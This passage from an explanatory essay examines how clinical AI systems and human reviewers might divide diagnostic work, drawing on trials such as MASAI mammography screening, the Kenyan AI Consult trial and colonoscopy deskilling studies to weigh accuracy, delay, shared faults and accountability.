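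The benefit of dividing cases shrinks as the AI improves. With GPT-4o, the AI in the experiment, the best split would give people 45.5% of a sample of 5,000 statements and beat the AI alone by an estimated 2.3 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web access, it would give them 13.9% and beat the AI alone by 0.4 points. Preventing one error would take about 20 human decisions with GPT-4o and about 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for the newer model are projections.

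### Confident errors

No human looks at the cases the AI keeps, so deferral can't catch errors the AI makes with confidence. In the invented example, suppose 30 of the 600 patients with clear images have metal implants, and all 12 of the AI's errors are on those patients. The AI is wrong for 40% of them, but a confidence threshold would still leave them all with the AI. If the radiologist is wrong on only 3 of the 30, she should read them, and the total would fall from 82 errors to 73.

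A rule learned from data could account for this, but only if the data record who has an implant and include enough of those patients. Otherwise, the hospital has only the AI's confidence to use, and *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that confidence alone is not enough to justify assigning a case to either the AI or the human.

The type of error matters as well as the number. Suppose all 12 of the AI's errors on clear images are missed fractures, while the radiologist's 30 errors are 5 missed fractures and 25 false alarms. If a missed fracture does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI's errors do as much harm as 120 false alarms, and hers as much as 75. She should then read the clear images, even though she makes more errors on them.

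In one of Rajpurkar and Topol's examples, the AI clears normal scans and sends only abnormal ones to a radiologist. Clearing normal scans this way would save the most time, but if the AI clears a scan that shows disease, no radiologist will see it and have a chance to catch the error.

### A harder and different caseload

People who receive only the cases that are difficult for an AI will probably be less accurate than before, even if they work just as well. In the example, the radiologist is right on 88.5% of all 1,000 X-rays. Under the confidence threshold, she reads only the 400 on which the AI's confidence is low, and she is right on 79% of them. A manager who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the new system had made her careless.

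Her performance might also really change, since a day of only difficult cases may be more tiring than a mixed day, and each case may take longer. The fact-checking experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people who received only uncertain statements were about as accurate as predicted, at roughly 64%. But they judged only eight such statements in a row, which is much less work than a radiologist's shift.

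The mix of cases also changes how a radiologist should interpret what she sees. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the AI clears 800 patients, 2 of whom have it. Of the 200 who go to the radiologist, 48 have the disease, which is 24%, compared with 5% of the original group. If she then sees a sign that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, she should put the probability of disease at 56%, rather than the 17% she would reach by starting from 5%.

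The higher figure is right only if the sign is equally informative among the patients the AI refers to the radiologist. If the AI referred this patient because of the same sign, she would be counting it twice. The referral itself gives her some information about the AI's judgement, even if she never sees its score, so separating the roles reduces the opportunity for correlation neglect but does not remove it.

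People may judge cases differently once the AI decides some of them, and this can make a large difference to the results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky consider a rule under which the AI marks statements as true when its score is above 58% and people decide the rest without seeing scores. If people judged the remaining statements exactly as they did when they judged all of them, they would be right 61.2% of the time. But they would know that the statements left to them were more likely to be false, and allowing for this raises the prediction to 65.3%. The researchers did not test this rule, but it shows how a simulation based on old decisions can underestimate the accuracy of a split. A simulation could also overestimate it if people overreacted.

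Radiologists may also change their behaviour for strategic reasons, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in the radiology study. For example, a radiologist who knows that a case was sent to her because the AI's prediction was uncertain may order an extra scan to protect herself from blame.

### Keeping the rule up to date

A deferral rule depends on past error rates, and these can change. A hospital may buy a new scanner, begin treating older patients or update its AI. Suppose such a change raises the AI's error rate on clear images from 2% to 6%, while the radiologist's stays at 5%. Ignoring the cost of her time, she should now read these images, but the old rule still sends them to the AI.

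Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that a designer can correct an AI system's scores as the data slowly shift, as long as someone keeps collecting true answers. Deferral makes those answers harder to collect. If the AI clears a patient and nobody examines the scan again, a missed disease may not be discovered for years. The hospital also stops learning how well radiologists would do on the cases they no longer read.

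To find out, the hospital could also send a random sample of the AI's cases to radiologists, without showing them the AI's decisions. A small sample can miss a problem. If the AI's error rate had risen to 6%, a check of 30 cases would find no errors about 16% of the time, even if the radiologists were always right. If a check of 300 cases found no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. A hospital that relies on deferral therefore has to keep paying radiologists to read some cases that the rule assigns to the AI alone.

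## What trials and deployments in real care show

Most of the evidence so far comes from reader studies, written cases and calculations on old records, where no patient's treatment depended on the answer. Of the 21 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, 18 were retrospective and none measured patient outcomes. Southwick quotes Eric Topol, who says for a similar reason that the *JAMA* essay's claim for AI "remains unproven".

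Even a study in a real clinic can measure the wrong thing. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the essay, the physician draws this lesson from decades of work on health care quality. Researchers in that field distinguish processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, or what happens to the patient. Some process measures predict outcomes well, but hospitals have adopted others on weak evidence, and doing better on a measurable process does not necessarily mean better care. Ranji points out that many of the studies in which AI beats physicians measure processes, such as choosing tests, naming diagnoses or following guidelines.

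A gain in diagnostic accuracy can lead to a much smaller gain in patients' health. Suppose an AI system corrects 60 diagnoses among 1,000 patients. In 40 of these cases, the illness would have cleared up anyway or the treatment is the same for both diagnoses. Of the other 20 patients, 10 never take the medicine. Accuracy has risen by 6 percentage points, but only 1% of patients are better off, and any harm from extra tests or drugs would reduce that benefit further.

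### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Ranji's main example is a randomised trial of an AI assistant in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see the patients there. The assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if it finds nothing to change, yellow for advice and red for a problem that needs review. Officers don't have to ask for its help, and they can ignore it.

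The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because an officer who had seen the AI's advice on one patient might apply it to the next. They gave 52 officers the assistant, and the other 51 used the same electronic record without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

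Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

The raw percentages and the adjusted result favour different groups. The share of patients in each group varied by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

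Ranji concludes that the process improved but the outcome did not. This fairly summarizes what the trial could show, but it is weak evidence that the assistant made no difference to outcomes. The trial was too small to confirm or rule out a reduction of five failures per 1,000, which would be about a quarter of all failures.

The improvement is clearer in the clinical notes than in the treatment patients received. When experts reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the assistant, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But these ratings depend on what the officers wrote down, and a prompt to fill in missing details can improve a note without changing the patient's care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, in treatment for high blood pressure, or in referrals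 of malnourished children, though some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, compared with a cost of 4 cents to run the model, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The trial also suggests that automation neglect is common in ordinary care. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 284 cases. The officers departed from the advice in 805 cases, so at least 521 of those departures (about 65%) were unjustified in the panel's view.

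The panel may have judged the officers too harshly. It worked only from records, while the officers had met the patients and may have known, for example, that a patient could not afford a test. And since the AI depended on the officers' notes, its good advice doesn't show that it could have conducted the visits itself.

In a case reported by Michigan Public (2026), the AI depended on the officer's examination. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, which can be a sign of a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day and credits AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show a limit of measuring outcomes at 14 days, since an infant with an undiagnosed heart defect may seem well then.

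Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers with and without the assistant worked side by side and could share what they learned, and Penda already audited its care closely, which left less room for improvement. GPT-4o was also an older model by the time the results appeared. Three of the researchers work for Penda, but the company would have little reason to advertise the main result.

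### Mammography screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for redesigning the work comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. In MASAI, an AI system's score set the number of radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

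1. The AI system, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists can see the score from the start. At scores of 8 to 10 the software can also mark suspicious areas, but they look at the images without these marks first.
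4. They recall women whose risk is in the highest 1%, unless the alarm is obviously false.

This workflow combines several remedies discussed earlier, dividing the work by risk and having radiologists read the images before they see the AI's marks. The recall rule also limits automation neglect where it could do the most harm, by requiring radiologists to have an obvious reason to dismiss the AI's strongest alarms.

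The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026).

| Measure | AI-supported workflow | Two radiologists, no AI |
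|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the programme found 29% more cancers. The small rise in recalls could be due to chance.

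The primary outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so they are a better guide to harm than the number of cancers found. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new workflow if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, so it passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the AI workflow prevents interval cancers.

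The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which turn up later. The published rates imply 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, against 262 and 93 in the other group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

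Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Part of the difference may be luck. The additional cancers all count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, but some are probably ones that the next screening would have found, and the AI workflow found them earlier. Others might never have caused symptoms. Detecting those is overdiagnosis, and treating them exposes women to surgery or drugs without any benefit.

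Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and that these were mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is the hoped-for result of earlier detection, but it can't rule out overdiagnosis. Results from later screening rounds and, eventually, data on deaths from breast cancer would be better evidence.

MASAI is evidence that a hospital can use AI to reduce radiologists' work without finding fewer cancers. It doesn't show whether the AI would have done better or worse alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. Comparing the AI's scores with the final diagnoses would only partly answer this question. If a radiologist dismissed one of the AI's alarms, the woman had no biopsy, so nobody knows whether the alarm was correct unless a cancer appeared later. The trial also had no group in which two radiologists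 simply saw the AI's output. It compared a redesigned workflow with no AI at all, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the marks, the recall rule or the way the scores divided the work.

### From old records to live clinics

MASAI used one AI system, and radiologists at one Swedish hospital read all the mammograms. Performance can differ a great deal elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published from 2015 to 2025, gives AI alone an average AUROC of about 0.89, but estimates that it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. It supports AI as a second reader in programmes that test it locally, but concludes that researchers have not produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists.

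An AI system that performs well on old records can still need adjustment when it goes live. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. Over 39 months of follow-up, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and its specificity was slightly lower. The researchers then connected the system to 12 working sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without influencing care. The live data differed enough from the old records that they had to recalibrate the threshold for calling a scan suspicious.

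Such a shift is more dangerous when the AI clears patients alone, because no radiologist is reading the same scans and might notice it.

### Letting the AI clear mammograms

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a direct test of AI alone. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's output available to them, and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three read every scan, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of first readers would have found.

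| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, well within the 15% shortfall the researchers had decided to accept. It missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged but caught 19 that both missed, so replacing the radiologists would have changed which women went undiagnosed.

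One radiologist and the AI together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone. This gain may not reflect synergy, because either of them could flag a scan, which tends to increase false alarms as well as cancers found. Dembrower and colleagues had also set the AI's threshold for working alongside a radiologist, and a lower one might have let the AI find some of the 15 by itself. In a simulation described in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, for example, the AI flagged scans scoring at least 8.74 when it worked with a radiologist and at least 7.57 when it worked alone. A fair comparison would give each arrangement the same number of recalls.

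"AI alone" also overstates the AI's role, since two radiologists still reviewed every case it flagged. Its decision was final only when it cleared a woman, and the study couldn't measure how often it cleared one who had cancer, because only women with a positive reading had further tests. The results therefore leave out any cancer that all three readers missed.

A Spanish study of 31,301 women tested a more cautious version. The AI classed low-risk mammograms as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% compared with standard double reading and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so the approach didn't meet the study's standard for being no worse on recalls.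 About seven more women were called back for tests for every additional cancer found. These figures don't count cancers that surfaced later in women the AI had cleared, so they don't show whether clearing them was safe.

The British GEMINI study used AI in the opposite way. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a live workflow in which radiologists first decided without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior colleagues reviewed the case. In this role, AI can prompt a recall but can't clear anyone. This protects patients from the cancers it misses, but it adds to radiologists' work.

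### Systems that act without a clinician

In a few narrow tasks, AI already makes decisions on its own. The longest-running example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the condition without a specialist interpreting the images. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, and those who test negative are screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to interpret, the system gives no result and the patient needs new photographs or a specialist.

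The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Judged against readings from a specialist centre, the system had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 91%, and it could give a result for 96% of patients. These are measures of accuracy, so they don't show that the system prevents blindness.

A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested whether autonomous screening reaches more people. It assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI examination during a normal clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the others within six months. The AI's main advantage was its availability. Because most of the comparison group went unexamined, the AI could help such patients without being more accurate than a specialist. Completing an examination is still a process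 measure in Ranji's sense, but retinopathy usually has to be found before patients can benefit from treatment.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European approval since 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality. Radiologists report the rest. In a Danish study of 1,529 patients, ChestLink flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but to miss so few, it could clear only 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would therefore have taken over about 8% of the hospitals' chest X-rays. This is an estimate based on past X-rays, and the software did not issue any reports during the study. In live use, the hospital would have to recheck a sample of the cleared X-rays.

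In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI software from the company Doctronic questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions and excludes riskier ones such as addictive painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software handles that class alone, and the software refers doubtful requests to a doctor.

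Doctronic supported its proposal with 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. That is indirect evidence at best, because urgent care is a different task from prescription renewal, where the main danger is overlooking a reason to stop the drug, such as failing kidneys. A good evaluation would follow patients for side effects and hospital admissions. It would also count the people who would otherwise have run out of medicine, because their alternative to AI may be no care, as it was for many patients in the ACCESS trial.

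All three systems work within a small part of medicine and hand off the cases they can't handle. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how AI would perform if it took on whatever problem a patient brought.

### The trial that is missing

None of these studies randomised patients between the options in dispute. A trial that could decide between them would need at least three groups:

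- **AI alone:** The AI's output is the decision, except in cases that it declines under a rule set in advance.
- **Ordinary assistance:** A clinician sees the AI's output and decides.
- **Redesigned assistance:** A clinician and the AI follow a workflow such as MASAI's.

All three groups should use the same AI system, or the trial would partly be a comparison of different software. The results for AI alone should include the patients whose cases it declined, because a system that answered only easy cases would otherwise look better than it was. A fourth group without AI would show whether any of the options improves on current care.

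Ranji asks for real-world comparisons that measure clinical outcomes, patient experience, safety and unintended consequences. In breast screening, this would mean counting interval cancers, advanced cancers and deaths, as well as unnecessary biopsies and treatment. In primary care, it would mean tracking treatment failure, hospital admissions and deaths over months instead of two weeks. The people who judge these outcomes should not know which group a patient was in. Researchers should store the AI's answer in every case so they can later check whether clinicians were right to overrule it.

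The main obstacle is size, because serious outcomes are rare. Suppose AI alone and redesigned assistance lead to exactly the same rate of interval cancers, and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing that AI alone is at most 20% worse. By a standard formula, each group would need about

2 × (2.8 / ln 1.2)² ≈ 470 interval cancers

The 2.8 reflects the usual 95% confidence interval and the 80% chance of success. At about 1.7 interval cancers per 1,000 women, this comes to about 280,000 women in each group, or more than 800,000 in all three. MASAI passed its own 20% test with far fewer women because its AI group had fewer interval cancers. If the two rates had been equal, the upper end of its confidence interval would have been about 1.35, and the trial would have failed. The same problem arises in primary care, where Agweyu and colleagues report simulations in which it took more than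 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events.

A paired design like that of Dembrower and colleagues needs fewer people, because every scan gets every kind of reading. Consent is also easier, because nobody has to go without a radiologist. But the design can't show how radiologists would behave if the AI had already taken most of the cases. It also works poorly for treatment, since giving a patient two treatments at once wouldn't show which works better.

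A trial of AI alone needs patients who will accept care without a clinician, and these patients may be younger or healthier than those who refuse. It also needs a way to rescue patients when the AI makes a dangerous mistake. If a doctor watches every case for such mistakes, the trial no longer tests AI alone. A doctor who steps in only when a patient gets worse or asks for help would interfere less, but would do little for someone whose slow-growing cancer the AI missed.

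The AI in a trial may be out of date by the time results arrive. MASAI stopped recruiting in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. A trial could allow updates under rules fixed in advance, but its result would then cover a series of systems, some perhaps better than others. Emanuel told Southwick that another reason for the lack of real-world tests is that arrangements for regulation, liability and payment are unsettled, but regulators will want evidence before they settle them.

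Mammography may be the best place to start, because cancer registries can reveal missed cases even if women never return to the same clinic. The AI-alone group could begin with scans scored 1 to 7, which MASAI treated as low risk and gave to a single radiologist. Even this step needs a proper trial. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies with the same software found that scans with a score of 10 contained 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers, but only 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. The rest of the interval cancers were in scans with lower scores, some of which an AI working alone would clear.

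## What each choice puts at risk, and who answers for it

A human reviewer may make a hospital's decisions worse by dismissing correct alarms and ordering needless tests, and this harm tends to fall on many patients. But she may also be the only person who would catch a serious failure, so removing her may cause rare but severe harm. A handful of severe errors barely changes the average accuracy that most studies report.

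### Delay and shortage

Review also takes time, and accuracy studies leave out patients waiting for a decision. In an interview in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, the health policy researcher Alon Bergman describes rural clinics that have lost most or all of their physicians, and patients who wait weeks or drive for hours to see one. He argues that using AI to help those who remain work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that having them see more patients may worsen burnout. In his view, only AI that works with little or no supervision adds capacity.

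Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients need prompt treatment. If a doctor reviews every case, the clinic treats 95% of the patients it sees correctly, but it can see only 750 in time. It would see about 75 of the 100 who need prompt treatment and help about 71 of them. Using AI alone, the clinic would treat only 90% correctly, but it could see everyone in time and would help 90 of the 100. Review therefore improves care for the patients who get it, but about 19 fewer patients get the prompt treatment they need.

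This advantage depends on the shortage. A clinic with enough doctors would help 95 patients with review and 90 without it. A clinic that can identify its most urgent patients could see them first, which would reduce the harm from delay. The delay also depends on how long review takes, which varies by task. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were no faster with AI, whereas those in the Swedish screening trial did 44% fewer readings under the new workflow.

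### Fewer errors, but worse ones

An AI system can make fewer errors than a reviewed system and still do more harm. Suppose that in 100,000 cases, doctors who review an AI's output make 3,000 minor errors, such as ordering a needless blood test, and 20 severe ones, such as sending home a patient who then dies. The AI alone makes 1,000 minor errors and 40 severe ones. If a severe error does w times as much harm as a minor one, AI alone does less harm only if

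1,000 + 40w < 3,000 + 20w

This is true when w is below 100.

| Harm of a severe error, in minor errors (w) | Total harm with review | Total harm from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,020 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 13,000 | 21,000 |

Counting all errors equally (w = 1) makes AI alone look almost three times as safe. Anyone who thinks a preventable death is worse than 100 needless blood tests should keep the reviewer. But the answer also depends on the number of severe errors, which are rare and hard to count. If the AI made 21 severe errors instead of 40, the threshold for w would rise from 100 to 2,000.

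AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the tool 60 written cases, varied each in 16 ways, and compared its advice on how urgently to seek care with the judgement of three physicians. The tool did well on cases of intermediate urgency, but it underrated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overrated that of 65% of non-urgent cases. If only 2% of users had an emergency, underrating half of those emergencies would lower the tool's overall accuracy by about one percentage point. The test used invented patients, and it doesn't show how doctors would have done on the same cases.

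Human review does not necessarily prevent severe errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 24 AI systems on requests for advice from primary care doctors to specialists. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. An omission is probably harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong statement, because nothing on the screen prompts her to question it. Physicians working with AI also left out many of its valuable recommendations and scored lower than many of the AI systems alone.

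The reviewer's value therefore depends on which errors she catches. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that if an AI system found 95% of the nodules on lung scans and radiologists found 90%, radiologists would still find some that the AI missed. Missing them could outweigh the AI's five-point lead if they were large tumours, but not if they were tiny, harmless spots.

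### The same mistake at every site

A fault in an AI system can affect every hospital that uses it. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at a radiology technology company, gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved. Every site with that tool would have the same weakness. Doctors' mistakes are not fully independent either, because doctors share training and habits, but one doctor's fatigue doesn't make doctors at other hospitals tired.

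Suppose 200 hospitals each have one severe human error every two years, or about 100 a year in total. If they all used the same AI instead, they would have no severe errors in most years, but one year in ten a faulty update would cause five at every hospital, or 1,000 in total. The long-run average would still be 100 a year, but a one-year trial of the AI would have a 90% chance of finding no severe errors, which would make it look perfectly safe.

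A shared fault is also easier to fix. Once someone finds it, the developer can correct it everywhere, whereas no single change would stop the scattered mistakes of doctors at 200 hospitals. If the hospitals in the example found the fault within a month, it would cause about 83 severe errors instead of 1,000, and the long-run average would fall to about 8 a year. How the AI compares with the doctors then depends mostly on how quickly someone notices the fault.

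Reviewers can help detect a fault even if they seldom correct individual cases. If they noticed the fault in only 2% of affected patients, there would be a 98% chance that at least one reviewer had noticed it by the 200th affected patient. Each hospital would have had about one such patient by then, so no hospital could recognise the pattern alone, and someone would have to collect reports from all of them.

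Checking a random sample of cases, which a hospital that relies on deferral has to do anyway, could give the same warning without letting anyone overrule the AI. If doctors read 5% of cases and would spot the fault in 40% of the affected patients they read, they would also spot it in 2% of all affected patients. This takes a twentieth of the labour of reading every case and avoids wrongful overrides, but it doesn't protect patients outside the sample until someone fixes the fault.

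### What happens to doctors' skill

Doctors who use AI regularly may get worse at working without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

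*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen, and the centres switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

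When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial that compared only days with and without AI would have shown an improvement of about 3 percentage points, even though the rate was no better than before the centres had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling in the comparison groups may have inflated the benefits reported in earlier trials.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had raised their earlier rates. The average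 number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but showed no clear lasting gain after the analysis adjusted for differences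 between patients.

The Norwegian results don't rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, and the less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. The Polish study measured doctors who worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors stop using AI.

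*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI held steady over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, points out that doctors found large adenomas less often with AI, and invasive cancers less than half as often. The letter suggests that the AI may have drawn attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study matched similar patients instead of randomising them, so fewer patients in the AI group may have had cancer to begin with. If the letter is right, however, the average detection rate improved while the most important errors became more common.

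### Two conclusions from deskilling

People on both sides cite deskilling. Emanuel and colleagues argue in *JAMA* that it is a reason not to rely on human review, because reviewers who lose their skill will catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but overrules 2% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, she corrects 250 errors and introduces 190, a net gain of 60 correct results. If deskilling lowers her catch rate to 30%, she corrects 150 errors and still introduces 190, a net loss of 40.

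Others conclude that hospitals should protect the skill. In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise a task less may put the time to better use, for example by checking parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it.

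Both conclusions can be right, for different tasks. If nobody will need to do a task unaided again, losing the skill does little harm, just as most people can manage without long division. But a hospital that expects its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes has to pay for the practice they need to stay able to do it. The worst arrangement is to keep doctors responsible for review without giving them that practice.

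Hospitals also need a fallback for when the AI is unavailable. According to Southwick, Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need skilled doctors who don't rely solely on AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. How many they need depends on the task, since a screening mammogram can wait a week but a suspected stroke can't. A second AI system could cover a fault in the first, but would be little use if the whole hospital lost power.

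Keeping up doctors' skill has a downside even when nothing goes wrong. If the Polish centres switched off the AI for one examination in twenty, and doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of those examinations instead of 25.3%, they would miss adenomas in about 1.5 more patients per 1,000. That may be acceptable for the sake of being ready for an outage, but a hospital can't justify it by accuracy on normal days alone.

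### Responsibility without control

Hospitals often keep a human in the process so that somebody is accountable for the decision. This works only if that person can change the outcome, which requires the time and information to judge the case, the authority to overrule the AI, and protection from punishment for overruling it reasonably. A doctor who must approve 200 AI-written X-ray reports in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, less than the 2.8 minutes that unassisted radiologists took per patient in the chest X-ray experiment. If she misses an error, blaming her would hide her employer's staffing decision.

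Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies and public bodies use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what the human does. They cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who warns that requiring human oversight can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The essay is conceptual and has no new data on how often this happens, but Toro-Tobon has much the same concern about responsibility shifting from developers to doctors.

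Some laws may encourage organisations to add a human who approves everything. Wilson and colleagues note that under the EU's data protection law, certain rights to an explanation apply only when a decision is "based 'solely on automated processing'". An organisation that adds such a person might avoid having to give those explanations. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would also have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

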